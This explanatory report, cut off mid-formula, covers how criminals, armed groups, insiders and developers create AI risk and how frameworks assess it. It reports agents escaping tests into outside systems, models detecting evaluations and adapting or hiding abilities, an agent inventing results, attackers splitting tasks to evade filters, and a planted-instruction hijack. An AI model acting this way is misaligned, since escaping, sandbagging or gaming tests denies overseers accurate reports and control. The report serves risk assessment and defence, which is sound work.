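Location is easy to disguise. Anthropic bars users in some parts of the world, yet TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) describes at least five cases in which users got round those controls. Purpose is harder to check, since a customer can lie about it and a harmful request may look like ordinary work. Hackers can also use the account of an honest business that has passed every check. Lee makes the same point about AI agents inside a company, where a successful login proves which account is acting but not that the company has authorised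 the work.

An attacker can also divide the job among suppliers, renting a computer from one, downloading a model from another and paying through a third, so that none of them sees enough to be suspicious. Pooling their records would help the suppliers detect this, but it would also let a group of private companies learn a lot about their customers' affairs.

Payment companies can still act after an attack. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, describes how the thieves moved and exchanged the money stolen from Binance through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. US agencies published a list of the thieves' addresses and urged exchanges and other private firms to block them, because the government needed companies in many countries to refuse the transactions. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

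#### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine showed how much a private supplier can affect a conflict between states. In February 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the American company SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine at a minister's request. The Ukrainian army came to rely on it for communications, artillery and drones. Later that year, Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that used Starlink. The service did not cover the area, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an urgent request to extend it. Musk later said agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this.

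In either version, one executive decided whether a state at war could use the service for an attack. The US Defense Department began paying for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which brought part of the service under a government contract. Russian troops obtained terminals through middlemen, and SpaceX had trouble telling these apart from Ukrainian terminals on the same front line. In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX limited the service there to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian units. This customer check worked because every terminal has to connect to the company's satellites. A drone that carries its own navigation and targeting software may need no connection, so a satellite operator loses influence as weapons become more autonomous.

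### Armed and criminal groups

Kyle Chan's essay in the Brookings collection lists seven ways in which malicious groups could use AI:

- **Cyberattack:** hundreds or thousands of agents look for weaknesses in parallel and write code to exploit them.
- **Deepfakes and misinformation:** groups produce false recordings of leaders, invented news of a crisis, or chatbots that spread rumours.
- **Phishing:** AI writes messages that imitate a colleague or friend and tailors them to each recipient.
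- **Biological and chemical weapons:** models help unskilled people find materials and follow laboratory procedures.
- **Data collection and targeting:** AI sifts public data to identify people, companies or agencies to attack.
- **Attack planning:** an attacker simulates the defenders' response and revises the plan.
- **Autonomous weapons:** drones or robots attack without a person guiding them and evade detection.

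AI can make an existing activity faster and larger, or it can give a group a new ability. It mostly does the first for phishing and disinformation, which people practiced long before AI, and the effects of both are hard to measure. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, for example, a fake recording appeared to show the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud. The candidate lost, but Boulanin and colleagues note continuing disagreement over whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped to make it. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones could more clearly lead to catastrophic harm, and the evidence on each is quite different.

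#### Cyberattack

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports that the victims included health care, emergency and government bodies, and that the criminal demanded six-figure sums from some of them to keep personal data private.

In November of that year Anthropic published an account of a more ambitious operation. Fortune (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it, with "high confidence", to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets around the world. The attackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences and split the work into steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to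 90% of the work, with people making four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could have used to check its account. Others pointed out that the attackers had used common hacking tools and doubted that AI had added much. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

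The complaint about missing evidence is fair, particularly because Anthropic both supplied the tool and judged its importance. But events have since shown that a model can carry out most of an attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker directing them. Lee also cites a case Google published in September 2026, in which an intruder inside a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The group in Anthropic's case worked for a state, but it used a commercial product, so a criminal gang could copy the method.

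#### Biological weapons

Chan considers biological weapons a particularly serious danger. Researchers have tried to measure the uplift from AI, meaning how much more someone can do with it than without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both, including the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times the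 other group's. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have given no help, but they probably did not triple the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

One reading of this result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that wrong advice from the models may also have held people back. The researchers reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 had used a workable combination and method at the bench, and 12 succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on step from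 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the notebook study and has reason to stress the danger. Even so, the notebooks are a good reason not to treat a trial of 2025 models as reassurance about those of late 2026. A new trial of the same size with current models would settle more than further argument about the old one.

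AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology problems than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Candace Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). Most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so neither group had an attacker's motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study in which AI systems without safeguards substantially helped with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

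Developers run their own trials before releasing a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared how well Reflection's new model and Kimi K3, another company's model, helped novices write a plan. The trial involved no laboratory work and had too few participants for statistical significance. Comparing a new model with an existing one is also a weakness, because every release can look acceptable if it adds only a little help, while the total help available to a novice keeps growing.

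Evidence from actual users is harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in September on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos models. Five cases concerned biological research and led the company to ban accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the users as scientists and reports that Anthropic could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate. Vaccine research can raise the same questions as weapons research.

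If any of these scientists had harmful aims, the trials with novices would understate the danger. Candace Chan and colleagues expect people with university training in biology to benefit more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. An organised group could combine several people's skills and equipment to act on such advice.

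#### Drones

Armed groups already use drones, mostly with a person at the controls. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Autonomy would let one person launch many drones at once, and it would make radio jamming, a common defence, much less useful.

Some groups are looking to AI for help building weapons. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Anthropic's September account includes attempts to use its models to develop drones and missiles, allegedly by people in China, Russia and Yemen. The mention of Yemen most strongly suggests a non-state actor, because the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of the country's north, have attacked ships with both drones and missiles. But the location alone does not identify the users, and asking a model for design help falls far short of fielding a weapon that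 picks its own targets.

There is little public evidence of an armed group using a fully autonomous weapon. The best-known possible case, in Libya in 2020, involved forces allied to the internationally recognised government. UN experts described the drones' autonomous mode but did not show that anyone had used it. A group that wanted such a weapon would have to obtain explosives, test the drones somewhere unobserved, and accept that they might strike its own members. A disciplined militia with territory could probably do this sooner than a small cell in a city.

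### Individuals

A lone attacker gains most from AI when the work is digital. A lone hacker used to need skill at every stage of an attack, or money to hire others, but an AI agent can now handle the stages where the hacker is weak. Individuals are evidently trying the same tools as organised groups, since Anthropic's September cases included "politically motivated individuals" as well as spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to WDBO, an American radio station.

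Company insiders already have access that outsiders might spend months trying to get. An engineer at a developer could copy a model's parameters, while a technician in a biological laboratory has keys, equipment and a plausible reason to order supplies. Candace Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass the checks that stop others, making a model's built-in safeguards less useful. Employers can reduce this risk by keeping access logs and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Insiders can also warn the public. Two days before Anthropic published its September report, one of its researchers announced that they were resigning because they believed the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly.

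Open-source developers publish code that anyone may use and change, and one volunteer's program can end up in products worldwide. In 2024, after spending about two years earning the trust of a small project called XZ Utils, a contributor using a false name added a back door to its software. The back door could have given the attacker access to a large share of the world's Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established whether the contributor was an individual, a gang or an intelligence service.

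Scientists share biological AI tools in much the same way. One survey found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. It examined the leading ones closely, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Safeguards in open tools can be fragile. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further.

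Hobbyists who run agents at home have little power individually, but many connect an agent to their email, files and passwords and leave it unattended. A flaw in popular agent software could let an attacker take over thousands of these machines and use them, along with their owners' accounts, to attack others. Few owners will study the settings, so the programmers who choose the defaults have more influence over this risk than the owners do.

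Independent security researchers look for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. In 2026 they also traced attacks by AI agents to OpenAI when the victims did not know who was responsible. They cannot force a company to respond or fix anything. Their strongest means of pressure is publication, which may alert criminals to a flaw that is still open. They usually compromise by telling the maintainer privately and publishing after a fixed period. Waiting becomes riskier as AI makes it easier for other people to find the same flaw.

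### Whether one person can be as dangerous as a state

Kyle Chan writes that small, inexpert groups and even individuals may now have abilities that once belonged to advanced militaries and other large state bodies. With AI, one person is already almost as dangerous as a state when it comes to a single break-in at a poorly defended company. This is much less true of a long campaign or a weapon that somebody has to build, because the need for materials, practical skill, money and secrecy still holds people back.

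A cyberattack needs no special materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that biological threats, unlike nuclear ones, start from materials abundant in nature. The most promising checkpoint for biological threats is the company that turns a digital sequence into physical DNA. These companies have often screened orders against known dangerous sequences, but Candace Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design working sequences that look very different. Bench-top machines also let some laboratories make DNA without placing an order. Qi Haotian, in the Brookings collection, argues that biological design tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. On that view, poor controls in one country can weaken the controls in all the others.

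The laboratory trials suggest that a lack of practical skill still stops most novices, though less reliably than the headline results implied. Robots may lower this barrier further. In one set of experiments, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A lone attacker who relied on a robot to make up for poor laboratory skills would still need unsupervised time on someone else's machine, which is a serious obstacle. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works.

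Attackers need money more to sustain a long operation than to get access to a model. The Binance attackers prepared for five months before they stole anything. A state can pay a team through years of failure and protect its members from arrest after a success, while a lone criminal usually needs to make money early and then has to launder it. Running thousands of agents at once also costs far more than a single subscription.

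Someone who works alone has no accomplices who might inform the police. But anyone who plans an attack with a model on a developer's servers leaves a record there. Anthropic, in remarks quoted by KEYT, expects AI companies to keep gaining "threat-relevant visibility" that governments lack. An attacker can avoid this scrutiny by running an open-weight model on a private computer, though these models are usually less capable. Developers' monitoring therefore protects against a given attack only until an open-weight model is good enough for it.

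## How a risk assessment takes non-state actors into account

A model that helps a trained chemist may be useless to a teenager, and a filter that stops a customer may do nothing about an employee. Assessors therefore have to study particular actors as well as the model. For each actor they write a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, with what means, by what steps and against what safeguards. Developers use different vocabularies for this work, but a full assessment has seven steps:

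1. List the actors who could cause the harm or contribute to it.
2. Record each actor's resources, intent and access.
3. Trace the steps from the AI system to the harm.
4. Measure the uplift that the system gives the actor.
5. Test the safeguards against someone with that actor's abilities.
6. Judge how much risk remains.
7. Decide who has to act on it.

### Listing the actors

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where analysis usually starts with an attacker. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) objects that the term implies somebody hostile, while some AI risks have no clear attacker. A risk assessment should therefore include an engineer who leaves a test machine connected to the internet as well as a thief. It should also include operators, contractors and outside testers.

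An actor's resources include skill, staff, time, money and equipment. Intent ranges from malice to carelessness, and assessors usually have to guess at it. The actor may have access to a chat window, an agent with tools, an internal version without filters, or a copy of the model's parameters.

A non-state actor's access to a model can matter more than the actor's skill. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) describes Anthropic's admission that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Most of those exchanges were presumably harmless, but an assessor who listed only customers would have assumed that the filters covered everyone who used the models.

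### RAND's scale of attackers

The best-known scale of attackers' resources comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) sorts attempts to steal a model's parameters, or weights, into five classes.

| Class of operation | Typical effort | Who might mount it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| 2. Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker |
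| 3. Organised crime and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A ransomware gang or an angry employee |
| 4. Routine work of leading cyber institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency |
| 5. Top-priority work of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A handful of states |

RAND matched each class of operation with a security level. A developer at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop operations of class 3 and below, which include most of those that non-state actors can mount. The scale covers only the theft of models, so it doesn't address someone who opens an ordinary account and uses prompts to get around a model's filters.

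Developers still use these levels, with adjustments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses SL4 as a rough standard for protecting the most dangerous models. The exact requirement would depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so companies under such a regime would not have to protect their models from theft by each other. Google DeepMind aligned its security levels with RAND's in 2025 and added a stricter "Security Level 2+" in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the addition.

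Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels in another respect. It once tied each dangerous capability to a numbered package of protections, and the third package had to withstand non-state adversaries. For industry-wide safety, it now recommends that developers make a strong written argument that the risk is low. An argument can take account of new circumstances, but a list of controls is easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's.

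### Tracing the path to harm

Chin's method, risk pathway modelling, breaks a path to harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as a hazard rather than a harm because the same knowledge supports medical research. The assessor then fills in the steps in between, such as obtaining materials and growing the pathogen, and looks for a way to block each one.

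Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the model succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether a human, an AI system or a combination of the two acts.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent or several are involved.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a simple chain or arises from feedback and cascading failures.
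- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a later consequence of one.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why these distinctions help. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, the agents were competent, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. An assessor who looked only for malicious customers or faulty answers would have missed the risk.

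Some of Chin's classifications are questionable. For example, Chin gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks an "internalized" reach, meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. But people who catch an engineered disease are involved only as victims, and many would live in countries with no connection to the attacker or the model. An assessor who copied this classification could leave these people out of the assessment.

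Conditions outside the model also determine whether an attack is possible. Qi Haotian's warning about weak laboratory oversight implies that assessors should examine these conditions. The same group with the same model can pose different risks in two countries, so a single worldwide rating does not show where an attack is easiest.

### Measuring uplift and testing safeguards

Uplift depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Reflection's trial compared a new model only with an existing one, a weakness that a fixed baseline avoids. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for one of its biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons similarly uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

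A fixed baseline measures how much AI as a whole has increased a danger, but it doesn't measure the effect of withholding one model. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, withholding another may achieve little. Anthropic allows this argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, but promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its contribution is small. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

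Tests can also miss abilities that better tools or instructions would bring out. OpenAI therefore treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

Safeguards need to be tested by people or machines about as capable as the attacker. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model past its safeguards, and by October 2026 it had also built an automated system to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares this system with all the participants in the company's bounty programmes for its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic's goal was for the system to match or exceed their combined findings, and it considers the goal met. This is good evidence of how well the safeguards would resist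 hobbyists and many criminal groups. It is weaker evidence for a state's hackers, who may spend years developing their best methods and have no reason to sell them to the company.

### Judging what remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not deploy a model unless its safeguards reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. It is difficult to decide what level is acceptable and how severe a harm must be before the assessment includes it.

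Two competent assessors could study the same ransomware gang and disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk simply because they use different thresholds. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, while Anthropic's policy concerns existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. If a model materially contributed to a ransomware attack that killed 60 hospital patients, the attack would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Chin's example.

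Company leaders make the final judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which the company's *Preparedness Framework* describes as a group of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards to senior management. According to the outside analysis of Google DeepMind's framework, the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. These leaders know their models well, but they also have a commercial interest in concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is one reason for outside audits.

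The last step in a risk assessment is deciding who must act, which is often someone other than the developer. A DNA supplier may be able to block a biological attack that a filter would miss, and a hospital may have to install a software update. Developers' frameworks mostly list the developers' own tasks, which can leave no one responsible for a risk that others would have to reduce.

### How the leading frameworks classify actors

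A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards a model must have, given its measured capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such frameworks and finds that they share components such as capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more safeguards. Many thresholds refer to the least capable actor whom the model could make dangerous. More people can cause a harm when it requires less skill.

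The first threshold in Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, covers people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who could use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers a team attempting something new with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The most demanding threshold covers AI that can automate the work of top research teams. At that point, Anthropic recommends defending against users backed by powerful states and against malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic makes these recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

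Anthropic already uses some security controls against its own staff, but the explicit requirement in its thresholds that no insider be able to cause a catastrophe applies only to extremely capable models. An engineer with a grudge could do serious harm well before models reach that level, for example by selling one that helps with cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, sets out three tiers each for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle tier concerns help for novices, and the top tier concerns experts developing a new threat or a system that completes the work without people. For cyberattacks, the middle tier concerns small organisations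 that could now operate on a larger scale. The top tier describes what the model can do to well-defended systems, regardless of the attacker's skill, which is sensible when the attacker only has to give the model a goal.

OpenAI also has the older *Preparedness Framework*, with "High" and "Critical" thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards at that level during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI was already replacing the framework by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted its systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier critique of the 2025 revision,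 praised the revision's attention to internal use but criticized it for not stating how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could help "low to medium resourced actors". This category is wider than the one Anthropic uses, a person with a science degree, because it can include a small, funded group. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that involves identifying risks, analysing the model's capabilities and explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas.

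The three companies agree most about novices and biological weapons, and less about insiders and the companies' own internal models, where an assessment can expose faults in the company that wrote it.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this status.

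Signatories to the code must assess four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must model how each could arise. Chin notes that the code uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. The broader term covers accidents as well as attacks.

The code requires developers to state which threat actors their security measures are meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. It counts a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages the company's work as an insider threat. A March 2025 draft set a minimum of RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) or its equivalent. The final text lets developers set their own security goals based on their models' capabilities, which makes those goals harder to compare.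 Developers don't have to protect the parameters of a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to the company that puts the model on the EU market. It is unclear whether they cover a research prototype that never leaves the company, or harm to people outside Europe, because the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. An ordinary operator, such as an accountancy firm that installs an agent, has no duties under the code.

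### What assessments often leave out

#### The developer as a source of risk

A developer that writes its own assessment can easily overlook its own part in the risk. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped in July 2026 because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The replacement monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed. That increase would have been hard to justify from an assessment that considered only customers.

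Government testers can make the same mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paused its riskiest tests after agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and systems. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. Tests of dangerous capabilities are themselves dangerous, so each needs its own threat model.

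#### Internal use

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone else can. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The company had also raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after that year's incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers a misaligned model less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. An assessment that covers only released products would leave out the larger of these two risks.

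Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model could evade human oversight. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. These reduce the gap in practice, even where the formal framework remains narrow.

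#### Several models at once

Most assessments examine one model, but attackers can combine several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users draw on different models at different points in an operation, along with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Suppose one model refuses to write malware but will translate threats to victims, and another will write malware but has poor language skills. Each could pass its own assessment, yet an extortion gang could use one to write its malware and the other to translate its threats. Developers could catch more of these cases by testing their models together with the best open-weight ones.

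The same problem exists between companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, but revised the policy in February 2026 because total risk depends on every frontier developer. Total risk does depend on all of them, but saying so makes it easier for each company to regard the remaining danger as somebody else's responsibility.

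#### Operators and foreign victims

Frameworks focus much more on malicious users than on careless ones. A small business that gives an agent too many permissions is not seeking a harmful capability or breaking a usage rule, so a test for harmful requests would not detect the problem. To find it, the developer would have to study how customers configure the product.

Risk assessments rarely treat people abroad as a separate group. A developer may estimate deaths or financial losses without recording which country would suffer them, whether its hospitals could cope, or whom to contact there. Adding a column for likely victims would take little work, and it would have given OpenAI a reason to find the right address at Services Australia before it needed to use it.

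### When a model suspects a test

Tests are useful only if the model behaves in them much as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was in one, and the percentage does not measure how often it changed its behaviour. But testers saw almost nothing of how this version acts when it does not consider that it might be in an evaluation.

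*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the institute's technical report, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI has noticed the same problem in its own models. The company says that newer models can often recognise a test and may give the answers that evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

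A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results in two ways. It may behave better than usual, so the tester underestimates its tendency to do harm, or it may hide what it can do, so the tester underestimates its abilities. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 test runs and suspects a test in 999 of them. The one-in-a-thousand rate describes how the agent behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Another 10,000 runs of the same kind would make that rate more precise but no more relevant to how the agent behaves when unwatched.

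A model that suspects it is being tested can also be more dangerous, because it may attack a real network that it mistakes for an exercise, as in some of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and how much this distorts a risk assessment depends on the actor being assessed. Uplift trials are less affected because researchers measure what human volunteers achieve with the model's help, although the model could still deliberately help them poorly. Assessments of accidents and loss of control are affected most, since they depend on what the model does of its own accord. Developers can make test environments more realistic by removing inconsistent data and tool responses that reveal the test. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. Records of real use are probably the best check,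 but they are available only after the model has had a chance to cause harm.

### A coding agent and four actors

Suppose a developer sells an agent that writes, tests and installs software. The agent runs on the developer's servers, and customers can connect it to their code and cloud accounts. Some customers maintain software for hospitals in other countries.

| Step | Developer | Careless operator | Criminal group | Insider at the developer |
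|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Large staff and thousands of machines | Small firm with no security specialist | Ten skilled people and several months | One engineer with expert knowledge |
| Intent | No wish to harm, but a release date to meet | No wish to harm | Extortion | Money or a grudge |
| Access | Every version, including unfiltered ones | The product, plus hospital passwords | The product, through false or stolen accounts | Parameters and internal tools |
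| Path to harm | Agent leaves a test and enters outside systems | Agent obeys a planted instruction and installs altered code in hospitals | Agent finds flaws and the group locks patient records | Engineer sells a copy and the buyers remove its safeguards |
| What to measure | Systems the agent can break into unaided | Bad code that reaches hospitals with and without the agent | Hospitals the group can breach with and without the agent | What buyers gain over existing open-weight models |
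| Safeguard to test | Isolation, live monitoring and power to stop a test | Default permissions and human approval of updates | Customer checks, filters and account bans | Two-person approval and limits on copying |
| Risk that remains | An unknown route to the internet | Customers who switch approval off | A move to another model | Staff who can override the controls |
| Who must act | Managers and test staff | The operator, and the developer through its defaults | The developer, hospitals and police | The board and security staff |

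Suppose the developer improves its filter to block 99% of malicious requests instead of 90%. The criminal group's success rate may fall sharply. The other three risks hardly change, because the developer turns the filter off for its own tests, the careless operator makes no malicious requests, and the insider's buyers remove whatever safeguards they can. A company that reported only the filter's improvement would mislead people about the agent's total risk.

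Requiring a person to approve every update would help most with a careless operator. It would also slow a criminal who had hijacked the operator's account, unless the criminal could also approve updates. It would not stop an agent from escaping a test or an engineer from copying the model's parameters.

The paths can also combine. The insider might sell to the criminal group, which would then have an unfiltered copy that it could keep using even if its accounts were banned. Adding up four separate estimates would miss that connection, so the developer needs a way to combine actors before it can give a single figure for the agent's risk. The hospitals have no contract with the developer and may not know that an agent maintains their software. Someone has to be responsible for warning them, and the operator is the only party in the table certain to have their contact details.

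## Calculating risk when many actors can cause the same harm

Even if each actor is very unlikely to cause a disaster, if there are enough actors, at least one probably will. The combined probability is simple to calculate, but the numbers used to calculate it are mostly rough estimates.

### From one actor to many

Let N be the number of actors able to cause a particular harm, and let p be the chance that any one of them causes it in a given year. Each actor then has a chance of 1 − p of not causing it. If the actors are independent, so that one actor's behaviour has no bearing on another's, the chance that none of them causes the harm is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance P that at least one does is therefore:

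P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in 1,000. P is then about 2% a year with 20 actors and about 63% with 1,000. To reduce the risk from 1,000 actors to 2%, p would have to fall to about one in 50,000, so safeguards would have to become 50 times as effective. Risk also accumulates over time, so the original 20 actors have about an 18% chance of causing the harm at least once in ten years.

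When P, the probability of at least one disaster in a year, is small, it is roughly N × p, the number of actors multiplied by the probability that each causes a disaster that year. Halving the number of actors then reduces P about as much as halving the danger from each. At higher values, P becomes less informative. If each actor has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, doubling the number of actors from 1,000 to 2,000 raises P only from 63% to 86%, although the average number of disasters doubles from one a year to two.

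### Dividing the actors into groups

Actors differ too much for one value of p to fit them all. An assessor can instead divide them into groups and estimate E, the expected number of harmful events a year:

E = Σ (N × r × g × w)

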